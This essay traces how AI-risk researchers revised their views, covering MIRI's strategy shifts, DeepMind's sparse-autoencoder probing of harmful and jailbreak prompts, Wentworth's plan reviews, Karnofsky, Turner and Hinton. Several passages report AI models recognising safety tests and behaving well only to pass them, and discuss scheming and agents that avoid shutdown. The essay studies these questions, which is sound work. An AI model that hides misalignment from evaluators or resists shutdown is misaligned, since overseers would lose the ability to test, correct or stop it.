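MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that its new hope in international agreements was only relative, but its public message soon became simpler. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024) wrote that the goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent disaster. In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments made an international effort to suspend such research.

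In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller, and MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI also held its first public fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It said that several members of Congress had found the book valuable, but that it was too early to be confident about its effect.

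For 2026, MIRI planned to produce less new material and help other people use what it already had. It wanted its governance team to write detailed proposals for different levels of political will, including laws to monitor AI chips. Its central budget estimate was $8 million. It was still supporting a small amount of alignment research.

### What changed and what stayed the same

MIRI's changes look less alike once we separate its view of the danger from its methods and its hopes.

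| Period | View of the danger | Method | Hope of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2003 | AI itself became the main concern, where it had been nanotechnology | From building AI quickly to learning how to make it safe | Fell |
| 2013 | Little change | From building communities to mathematics | Success was "difficult, but possible", as Soares later put it |
| 2017 to 2018 | Little change | Added software experiments and a search for a new way to build AI | Rose |
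| 2020 | Little change | Gave up its main programme and looked for another | Fell |
| 2023 to 2024 | Little change | From research to policy and communication | Fell for research, rose slightly for government action |

MIRI's threat model has changed fundamentally only once, more than twenty years ago. Since about 2003, MIRI has held that a superintelligent AI would not be benevolent by default and that making it benevolent would be extremely hard. MIRI has also believed since its founding that superintelligence could be enormously good for humanity, and Bourgon wrote in 2024 that it would be a tragedy never to develop it.

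Changes in MIRI's timelines are harder to trace. Yudkowsky's target in 2000 was a deadline rather than a forecast, and in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) he warned that being concerned about superintelligence didn't mean he expected it soon. In 2018 Soares reported considerable disagreement among the staff. When most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, their median forecast was nine years until AGI and their mean was 14.6, with one person forecasting 52. Without earlier polls, nobody can say how much those people's forecasts had changed.

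Clara Collier, who reviewed the 2025 book for Asterisk magazine, thinks MIRI's threat model should have changed more. She writes that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed", even though today's AI systems are nothing like those Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 and learn from human writing, which contains human values.

The MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky's case never depended on how people would build AI. The employee argued that a system powerful enough to do what people most want from it would be very hard to make safe whatever its design, and that current systems add to the difficulty because nobody understands how they work inside. The employee compared this to playing a very strong chess program, where you can be confident that you'll lose even though you can't predict its moves.

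If the argument doesn't depend on the design of the AI, news about the design is no reason to drop the argument. But the design matters a good deal to the chance of making AI safe, since MIRI spent three years looking for one that people could align. Another commenter objected that MIRI claims superintelligence will very probably kill everyone, which is much narrower than claiming it will be hard to make safe. An AI might be unsafe without killing everyone, or it might take control and then strike a bargain with people. The commenter argued that MIRI couldn't rule out such cases without showing how real systems work.

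The same discussion included a small example of how people can misremember old opinions. A critic remembered Yudkowsky saying in about 2015 or 2016 that hand-written symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. Another commenter found that Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that traditional symbolic AI would never produce general intelligence. In January 2026 the critic looked up the old exchanges and reported having misremembered important details.

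### Final plans or long shots

One reading of this history is that MIRI repeatedly treated its latest plan as the last one. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. (Its author later said that the wider conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky needed to be either defended more fully or removed.) Yudkowsky's announcement that the theory of general intelligence had arrived fits this reading well, as does Duleba's insistence that nothing less than a shutdown will be enough.

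On the other reading, MIRI took on a series of projects it considered unlikely to succeed and dropped them when they failed. Bourgon writes that MIRI should abandon any old belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. The employee described its projects as experiments that each have a small chance of success, and said that staff seem to be "pretty calibrated" when they privately estimate a project's chances.

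The failures alone aren't enough to decide between the two. MIRI has had three main technical plans: the seed AI, the mathematics and the 2017 programme. None of them has produced a way to make superintelligence safe. If each had an independent one in ten chance, all three would fail 73 per cent of the time. If each had an even chance, all three would fail only one time in eight. The failures would count against MIRI's judgment if it had thought the chances were good. But it described those chances in words such as "a shot", and the employee gave no percentages that anyone could check.

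The documents from 2018 onwards support the long-shot reading on whether a plan would work, but less so on how long it would remain the best one available. Soares could think the 2017 programme would probably fail and still be surprised that he gave it up so soon. His decision against outreach may also have been right in 2018, since the public response that changed MIRI's mind came after the release of ChatGPT. But he wrote little about what would make him reconsider.

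By Bourgon's dates, MIRI's main focus changed around 2003, 2006, 2013 and 2017, after periods of three to seven years. Someone who joined in 2018 to work on the new programme therefore had good reason to expect a different main plan by the mid-2020s, even without knowing what was wrong with the current one.

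## Two technical research programmes reviewed by their own authors

The leaders of two other technical programmes left better records of their expectations than MIRI's leaders did. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried to read the internal workings of language models. John Wentworth set out to build a theory of how minds form concepts, a project similar to MIRI's mathematical work on agents. He published his plan in 2021 and reviewed it around the end of every year up to 2025.

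### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Looking at them one at a time rarely helps, because the same number may rise in response to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a language model's activations in a form people may find easier to read. Researchers first run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. The SAE turns each list of activations into a much longer list, with about 131,000 entries in some of DeepMind's versions, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is called a latent and has its own fixed pattern of activations. The SAE multiplies each pattern by the value of its latent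 and adds up the results to rebuild the original list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many latents at once, but researchers don't specify which concepts the latents should represent.

Afterwards, researchers collect the passages that make a latent active and try to say what they have in common. For example, a latent that is active only on question marks is easy to label. Many researchers hoped that each latent would stand for one concept the model uses, so that they could eventually list everything a model might be thinking about, including any plan to deceive people.

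But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with. For a long time, researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt the activations with a given number of latents.

### The test at DeepMind

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, including Nanda, published a more practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious tasks one day, they should already allow researchers to do something they couldn't do before. They tested SAEs on detecting whether a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful.

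The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Smith and colleagues compared it with probes that could use only one or a few SAE latents. They predicted that the SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts, because an ordinary probe might pick up accidental patterns in the training examples, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would have to rely on the concepts that mattered.

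They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

The prediction was wrong. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means it rated every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A probe with a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, a probe fit them and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

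Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs were evidently losing information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

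SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The team corrected this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

### How much one result could settle

Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening, but said it would not have changed their direction by itself. Other teams had reported similar disappointments. In a parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs sometimes beat other methods on individual data sets, but that adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative,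 although they "really wanted SAEs to win".

The DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. It thought SAEs would remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour but were unlikely to transform interpretability, and it suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

The team also became less sure that its test had been a good one. Even a perfect SAE might fail if "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, which would be a basic problem for anyone who wants to find such intent inside a model. But perhaps these SAEs had missed some concepts or learned them badly, and better ones would succeed. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

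A reader objected that a linear probe learns the human definition of harm directly from labels, while an SAE may find the model's own, slightly different definition. The reader suggested that, if so, it would be fairer to test whether SAEs can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion that people who had wanted a complete and accurate account of a model's thinking did have to change their minds a lot, but that he had expected less and so had less to revise. To support this, he quoted messages from 2024 in which he had suggested that a poor understanding of models might already be enough for useful safety work. People remember their old opinions badly, so these dated messages are much better evidence than his recollection would have been.

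### The case for a pragmatic approach

Nanda reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that his team had made a broader change over the previous year, moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for making AGI go well and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable task on which success would indicate real progress. It tries simple methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

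His main example was how Anthropic's researchers repaired a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without understanding most of what the model was doing. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. The researchers identified a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it while the model was running. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 per cent of the time.

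*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team's work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024, taught it little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make activations readable. This was because the team was measuring how well SAEs reconstructed the activations, and couldn't tell what a better score meant for what SAEs could do. The team learned far more once it set practical tasks.

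Stable views are therefore not always good evidence that a research programme is sound. The DeepMind team could have gone on improving its scores for another year without finding much reason to change its mind, whether or not the programme was sound.

The March experiment was only one cause of the later change. Nanda also writes that more capable models had made it possible to run experiments on new questions, and that progress on ambitious interpretability had disappointed him. He says the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems useful. Introducing an interview with him, Wiblin reports that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision he once had for the field was probably dead.

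### Researchers who still want a full understanding

One critic of the essay thought its reasoning would steer people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and they might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The critic worried that much of the field no longer aimed to solve misalignment. Another commenter replied that many people believe a series of modest improvements can greatly reduce the danger, and that most progress happens this way.

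If the critic is right, failing a practical test after a year or two is weak evidence against a programme, because a deep theory may have no uses until it is nearly complete. But supporters of a mistaken theory could make the same argument for just as long, so they would need some other way to tell whether they were making progress.

The comment *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* defends ambitious work on the grounds that a full understanding might let people guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, while the pragmatic approach may only make existing safety methods somewhat more effective. Nanda could accept this and still disagree about the chance of success. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by listing cases in which it led to better AI systems, including a leading image classifier in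 2013. Those cases support the pragmatic approach at least as well, since none of them required a complete account of a network.

By contrast, a critic who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems called the outcome "entirely foreseeable", and had published doubts about it beforehand. But most ambitious research methods achieve less than researchers first hope, so a sceptic will often be right without knowing what will go wrong.

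*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports the DeepMind team's complaint about how researchers had judged SAEs. It tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data made from features the researchers had chosen, so they knew the right answer. Three of the designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well and still miss nearly everything researchers want it to find. This counts against the SAEs of the time, but not necessarily against the aim of understanding a network completely, which another method might achieve.

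### Wentworth's plan

Wentworth offered an explanation for such failures well before DeepMind's test. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he complained that interpretability researchers picked a convenient unit, such as a single neuron or a direction in the activations, and assumed that models store concepts in that unit. He thought they needed a theory of which concepts to expect before they could recognise them in a network. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, came to doubt that a model has a set of true concepts.

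His theory concerns "natural abstractions", summaries of the world that very different minds would all find useful. In a box of gas, collisions soon amplify any small uncertainty about the molecules' positions and speeds until those details are useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have reason to describe the gas by those three quantities. If the same is true of trees or human values, people might be able to find these concepts inside an AI and direct it towards the ones they choose.

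In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth gave this programme a better than even chance of working before AGI killed everyone. In later reviews, he revised both those odds and his expectations of what would happen next.

| End of year | Chance of success | Time until AGI | What he expected or planned next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Above 50 per cent | Median of about 10 to 15 years | Working algorithms by mid-2022; a shared framework for the field in about 5 years |
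| 2022 | Slightly higher | 20 to 30 per cent on about 5 years; median longer | 40 per cent chance that the field converges on a common problem within 1 to 2 years |
| 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Tests on an image generator, perhaps leading to a product |
| 2024 | Below 50 per cent | About 10 years, or 2 to 3 if the newest models could soon improve themselves | Three to four times his current productivity |
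| 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Finding the next "foothold" in the theory |

In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he wrote that his gut feeling in 2021 had been that the work would take about eight years, with three for the main concepts and five for making them work in practice. He had given more cautious odds in public from the start, because projects usually take longer than planned and he expected bad surprises. Few of the researchers in these records separated their gut feelings from their forecasts so clearly.

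His first review was cheerful, although he had missed his most definite target, which was to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022. He and a colleague tried this on the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, and it basically failed. He had also spent less time than planned on research, because he had said yes to nearly every conference and had trained many newcomers. But his gut feeling was that progress was on or slightly ahead of the eight-year estimate, and he became a little more optimistic.

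Other people's work encouraged him most. Theorists and interpretability researchers seemed to him to be arriving at the problem he was working on, and he thought a shared framework was forming faster than expected. Much of his overall optimism depended on this convergence. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on it, and his odds had fallen below even. The following year DeepMind turned to practical tasks, which took a leading team further from the common theory he had hoped for.

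Wentworth also changed his mind about what target to aim an AI at. In 2021 he wanted an AI that learns and pursues human values. A conversation with Yudkowsky led him to take corrigibility (roughly, letting people correct or stop the system) more seriously. He decided that researchers would have to find out which of several targets an AI's own concepts could express. His daily work stayed the same because he had chosen a problem that he thought had to be solved for any of these targets.

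That choice is a sensible way to prepare for a change of mind, and it worked here. But it also makes the work harder to test, because if understanding abstraction would help almost any plan, the failure of one plan gives him little reason to stop.

### An experiment and a review

Wentworth also ran experiments with his colleague David Lorell. In late 2023 and early 2024, they spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on their theory. They hoped that changing the right quantities inside an image generator would change recognisable features of the image, such as the position of someone's head. The editor didn't work very well, and they later called the project a fairly major mistake because it had taught them so little.

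The DeepMind team learned more from its failure because it had a rival method to beat and a prediction about where SAEs would win. The image editor was deliberately built in a hurry, so its poor results could mean that the theory was wrong or merely that the editor was rushed. Wentworth's standards had also risen. In 2022 he reported that an experiment on a small image network had gone quite well. He later said that the 2024 attempt had reached about the same level of success, but he had been aiming for much more.

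Wentworth's three-year estimate for the main concepts would have run out at the end of 2024. A year later, *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) described one firm foothold in the theory, which he had reached by 2023, and a search for the next. It called the study of how minds store abstractions "wide open" and didn't compare this progress with the old estimate. One reader said progress looked slow compared with his earlier statements about how close he was, and another asked for his current timeline.

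Reflection changed Wentworth's views, and his yearly reviews made the changes visible. But he could choose each year which expectations to revisit, and in the most recent review he left out the odds and dates that would have been easiest to check.

### What would make them stop

The DeepMind team published its prediction and reasoning in the same report as the result, so outsiders can't tell how firmly it had committed to the prediction beforehand. It had apparently not decided how much a failure should change its plans, since Smith and colleagues write that they found this "unexpectedly hard to reason about". They did say what might bring them back to SAEs, such as significant progress on the method's main flaws, but set no threshold. Nanda's later essay recommends putting a time limit on exploratory research and then checking it with a practical task, a rule the team drew partly from its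 experience with SAEs.

In 2021, and again in 2023, Wentworth wrote that he would make a large change to his strategy only when AGI was about 18 to 24 months away. That would leave time to build something from whatever theory existed by then. The 2025 review says only that he and Lorell mostly plan to keep working on foundations "until very late in the game".

This condition depends on Wentworth's own timeline, which other people can't know unless he publishes it. At the end of 2024 he leaned towards the slower of his two scenarios, in which he thought interest in AI would probably collapse within a year or so. That collapse didn't happen, and by November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027. If Wentworth agreed with them, his rule would probably require him to change strategy now.

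He also said in advance what would change his timeline. In the comments on *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), he wrote that AGI probably required one more advance as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and that he would expect AGI to take a fair bit longer if a couple of years passed without one. Two years later he still thought one such advance was probably missing, and in his slower scenario, AGI was about ten years away, towards the later end of his original range.

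He wrote in 2022 that theory had advanced faster than expected and practical use more slowly, which could mean that the theory was losing touch with reality, but the gap was too small to worry him yet. When a reader reminded him of this after the image editor failed, he replied that putting the theory into practice had been about as hard as he expected. He had never said how large the gap would have to become, or how long it would have to last, before he would conclude that the theory was wrong.

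## Researchers who publicly withdrew a view

Wentworth has revised his plan several times but kept its central idea. Yudkowsky went further and publicly withdrew a view he had defended, writing that his early plan for a superintelligence could have killed everyone. Carlsmith came close to a withdrawal when he raised his published estimate of 5 per cent. In most such cases the old text survives, with its date and sometimes a stated confidence, so readers can compare what the person wrote then with what they later remember thinking.

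### Karnofsky's objections to work on AI risk

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was running GiveWell, a charity evaluator he had co-founded, and people kept asking him to evaluate MIRI. He explained in a post on the forum LessWrong why he wouldn't recommend it.

MIRI hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals in harmony with human ones. Karnofsky thought that if MIRI built such an AI and switched it on, the chance of catastrophe would be above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that it was safe. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

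Karnofsky also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent, in contrast, would carry out the best action it found. He expected that people could run even a very capable AI as a tool, since they could run nearly all existing software that way.

He also objected that MIRI's account of the future was too specific. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

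Four years later, Karnofsky (2016), by then at Open Philanthropy, announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that his view had changed. He gave his reasons in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. By early 2015, less than three years after his post, he had come to believe that AI systems with the wrong goals were a real risk. In 2016 he argued that work on the problem was an outstanding opportunity for donors.

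He changed his mind mainly because of what he learned about experts. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has a community of experts, and that if they ignored MIRI they probably had strong arguments against it. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues mostly had no such arguments, and either weren't interested in the subject or worried that talking about it would make them look unserious.

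In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was much like MIRI's. He writes that he would have "strongly predicted" that machine-learning researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

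He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by scoring what it does. He now thought agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it might be very hard to see how such systems reached their decisions.

### How far Karnofsky had foreseen the change

Karnofsky had said for years that he might change his mind. In a GiveWell blog post (2010), he called himself "open to changing my mind in either direction", and in 2012 he described his views as very open to revision. But that year he also wrote that he was unlikely to think well of MIRI's work until MIRI answered his objections or changed its positions. In the end, other people's reaction to a book that MIRI hadn't written influenced him most.

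People can be right that they might change their minds and still be poor at predicting what would persuade them. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky mentioned MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements, but mainly as evidence about the organisation's competence. A supporter who wanted to persuade him would have learned from his post to work on the distinction between tools and agents, and probably wouldn't have guessed that he would change his mind most after seeing that the experts had no good reply.

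In 2012 he gave the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals less than a 10 per cent chance of mattering. Under the averaging rule, he could then have given at most a one in five chance that he would ever think it as likely as not to matter. We can't tell whether he came to think so, because in 2016 he called the risk real without giving a number.

The change was also narrower than a summary might suggest. He withdrew his inference from the experts' silence and much of his confidence in tools. But in 2010 he already believed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that people laughed the subject off. His estimate of a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe also shows that he did not think superintelligence was harmless.

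In Open Philanthropy's document, he also considered whether he had been "mistaken", by which he meant that he could easily have changed his mind sooner. He didn't feel that he could have, since he had listened to the other side and understood its arguments. He added that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones, or more so. So after a large change, he again thought his views might change further, and again didn't say how much.

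More generally, Karnofsky had become more willing to act on arguments that nobody could test yet. In 2007 he had thought people mostly find good ideas through trial and error. He later read about the history of science and philanthropy and was surprised how often people had succeeded by reasoning carefully from few facts. Alex Turner, one of the researchers McLean interviewed, moved in the opposite direction after several years of proving theorems about AI.

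### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Many arguments that AI is dangerous, including the one behind MIRI's mathematical work, rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized part of this idea.

They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Its action in each state determines the next state, or the probabilities of several possible ones. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

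Turner illustrated the idea with a small game. The agent can take some candy now and keep it forever, or wait and then choose permanently between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. If the agent cares only about the long run and each outcome gets a random reward between 0 and 1, the three outcomes are equally likely to be the best. Two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

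Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The formula is the average of (1 − γ)/γ × (V − R). V is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from that state, with each later step worth γ times the one before, and γ lies between 0 and 1. They subtract R, the reward for already being in the state, because the agent can't affect it. In the game, an agent that has taken the candy has no choices left, and its power is 1/2. An agent that has waited can take the better of two outcomes, so its power is 2/3. Waiting therefore seeks power, in their sense, compared with taking the candy.

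The main results don't depend on rewards being random. If three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, are assigned to the three outcomes in all six possible ways, candy is best in two and waiting is best in four. Whenever candy is best, swapping its reward with the chocolate's makes waiting best, so every assignment that favours candy has a partner that favours waiting. Turner and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the same reasoning works in any finite environment where one action leads to a copy of all the options that another leads to, plus others.

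Being switched off is much like taking the candy, because the agent then stays in one state forever. Suppose it could otherwise end up in any of 999 other states. If every state has a different reward, being switched off is best in only one of every 1,000 ways of assigning those rewards to the states. For most reward functions, then, an agent that maximises its long-run reward will avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, too, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

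Turner and colleagues acknowledged limits to these results. The agent must see its whole environment and behave perfectly, and "most" counts every reassignment of rewards equally, although designers try to choose good ones. The team also wrote that they didn't yet understand when seeking power would mean taking it from others. But they expected "the key conclusions to generalize" beyond perfect agents, an expectation Turner later gave up, and they hoped future work would extend the theory to trained systems.

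### The step from theorems to trained systems

In May 2023, about three and a half years after the paper's first version, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post on the theorems. He still thought the post was beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims", but now also "practically irrelevant to alignment". He warned that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training and could harm readers' intuitions.

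He gives his reason in another essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, a network acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network to do more of what scored well. The trained network doesn't necessarily know about the score or try to raise it. An optimal policy for a reward function may therefore be nothing like the system produced by training with that function, and people may learn little about trained systems from theorems about optimal policies.

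Experiments with simple agents illustrate the gap between what designers reward and what an agent pursues. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes one in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

That example supports Turner's point, but it is not very reassuring, because an agent that wants keys may also find power useful. In a later paper, Turner and a co-author dropped the assumption of perfect behaviour. They proved that if changing a setting in a process can produce agents with many different aims, then under suitable conditions most settings lead to power-seeking. Turner thinks this version is more likely to apply to real systems. Although he withdrew a particular use of the theorems, he still accepts the mathematics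 and thinks the theorems may still be informative about agents that plan towards goals of their own.

Turner heard the main objection well before he accepted it. In an online exchange, a critic told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was a mistake, because no real system is close to optimal. The critic added that the goals a network might learn are very different from the reward functions its designers might write. Turner restated both points correctly and agreed that the second mattered, but he remained highly sceptical that the idealised theory could make anyone's reasoning worse. He compared using the theory to the way a physicist starts with a spherical cow and adds the details later.

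Turner later added a note to his reply, saying that he had been very wrong and that not listening had made his work much less useful. He had been able to state the argument that later persuaded him, and state it fairly, but he hadn't expected it to change his mind. His case therefore doesn't fit the earlier explanation that people may underestimate change because they can't imagine the argument that would persuade them.

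### A separate objection to the theorems

Thorstad, the philosopher whose very low estimate of AI risk Carlsmith discussed, thinks the theorems fall short for a different reason. Even if power would help with many goals, intelligent agents might not pursue it, and those that did might not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

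The comparison works only if AI systems have scruples of this kind, and much of the disagreement is about whether they do. Thorstad replies that language models already understand morality quite well. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence instructed to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But this is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do because, as Thorstad notes, a system planning to disempower people would have no reason to tell them.

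Turner's objection would matter even if Thorstad's failed. If training doesn't produce agents that maximise the reward they were trained on, the theorems about such agents are the wrong place to start, even if the later steps are sound.

### How Turner became less worried

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argued that there was little evidence that future language models would threaten humanity without anybody directing them towards large tasks. He also wrote that the thousands of hours he had spent proving theorems about power were in the wrong direction.

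Turner mainly criticized a counting argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can safely act on its own. According to the argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer because many goals would lead an AI to scheme, while only a few would make it honestly do what it was trained to do. Turner, who joked that he was an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had written two papers of them, answered with an example from arithmetic.

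Researchers trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 9,999 using just 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, and it learned to add numbers it had never seen. Almost every possible rule that gives the right answer for all 992 pairs gives wrong answers for most of the rest, so by the counting argument, the network should almost certainly have learned one of those bad rules. Training evidently favours some rules over others, so we can't use a count of the possible rules to predict which one it will find.

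Evan Hubinger, who has defended the possibility of scheming, responded to a similar criticism by saying that he was counting settings of a network's internal numbers, not the rules those settings produce. Counting settings would be better, because many settings can produce the same rule. Turner answered that nobody understands these settings well enough to count them, and noted that Hubinger agreed.

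Turner accepts that refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, but he thinks its probability falls sharply once people stop relying on the counting argument. That is true for anyone who expected scheming mainly because of that argument. People with other reasons would need to lower their estimate much less. By September 2024, Turner was no longer very pessimistic about technical alignment and thought most of the remaining danger came from misuse. He still worried about people giving AI agents large tasks, competitive pressure to hand decisions to machines, and the concentration of power.

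Turner still warns people about AI. In 2026 he told an audience of policymakers, executives and journalists in Delhi about a group of AI systems that had gone rogue that summer. It would be misleading to say simply that he became less worried, because a person can be less afraid of one threat model and keep campaigning about others.

The favourable reception of *Superintelligence* did more than anything else to change Karnofsky's mind. A decade later Turner called a passage in the same book nonsense because it describes reinforcement learning as creating systems that seek to maximise reward. Turner became less worried partly because of how reinforcement learning works, although it had been one of Karnofsky's reasons for becoming more worried. Their views don't directly contradict each other, since training could produce agents that pursue something other than reward, but the two cases make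 it hard to say that people who study the subject for longer always move the same way.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was not known mainly for alignment research. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. Within days he gave a new estimate of five to 20 years, but said he had little confidence in it.

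The latest language models had impressed Hinton, and he had come to think digital systems have an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data and then share everything they learned, while people can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking and writing.

Bengio described a similar change to a US Senate committee in July 2023. He said that he and many other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He had known about the arguments for danger long before that. He had signed the open letter on AI safety that came out of the 2015 conference that helped persuade Karnofsky. Karnofsky noted, however, that the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's case.

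Hinton's old and new ranges don't overlap, which suggests that he was badly surprised. But he hadn't attached a probability to the old range, and the words "or even longer" make it more an impression than a forecast. If he had given AI smarter than people a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, he could consistently have allowed up to an 11 per cent chance that he would later raise that figure to 90 per cent. If he had given it 1 per cent, he could have allowed only about a 1 per cent chance. Without a number from before 2023, nobody can tell which is closer to what he believed.

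Their cases also show that a person can accept an argument for years without acting on it. Both men's public stances changed much more than their familiarity with the subject, and the main new information was that the danger might arrive within their colleagues' careers.

### The changes nobody announces

These public withdrawals are a poor guide to how often researchers change their minds. Researchers whose views stay the same have nothing to withdraw, and those who change their minds and quietly move to another project may not write about it. Someone who reads only the withdrawals could conclude that nearly everyone has changed their mind, or that only a few have.

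Psychologists have tried to find out how many changes of view stay private. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer trusted one of their own published findings. The project accepted a case only if the main problem was in the theory or methods and the researcher took responsibility for it, so somebody else's failure to replicate the study wasn't enough. Thirteen researchers contributed statements.

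Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey of scientists in a range of fields. Almost half of the respondents had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and few of those had made this public. People with doubts may have been keener to answer the survey, so the true share among scientists could well be lower. Even so, most such doubts are evidently missing from the public record in those fields.

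Nobody seems to have run the same survey among alignment researchers. The closest is a survey by Clarke and colleagues, in which most respondents remembered lowering their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Probably no more than a few of them publicly recanted, partly because many had probably never defended the scenario in public.

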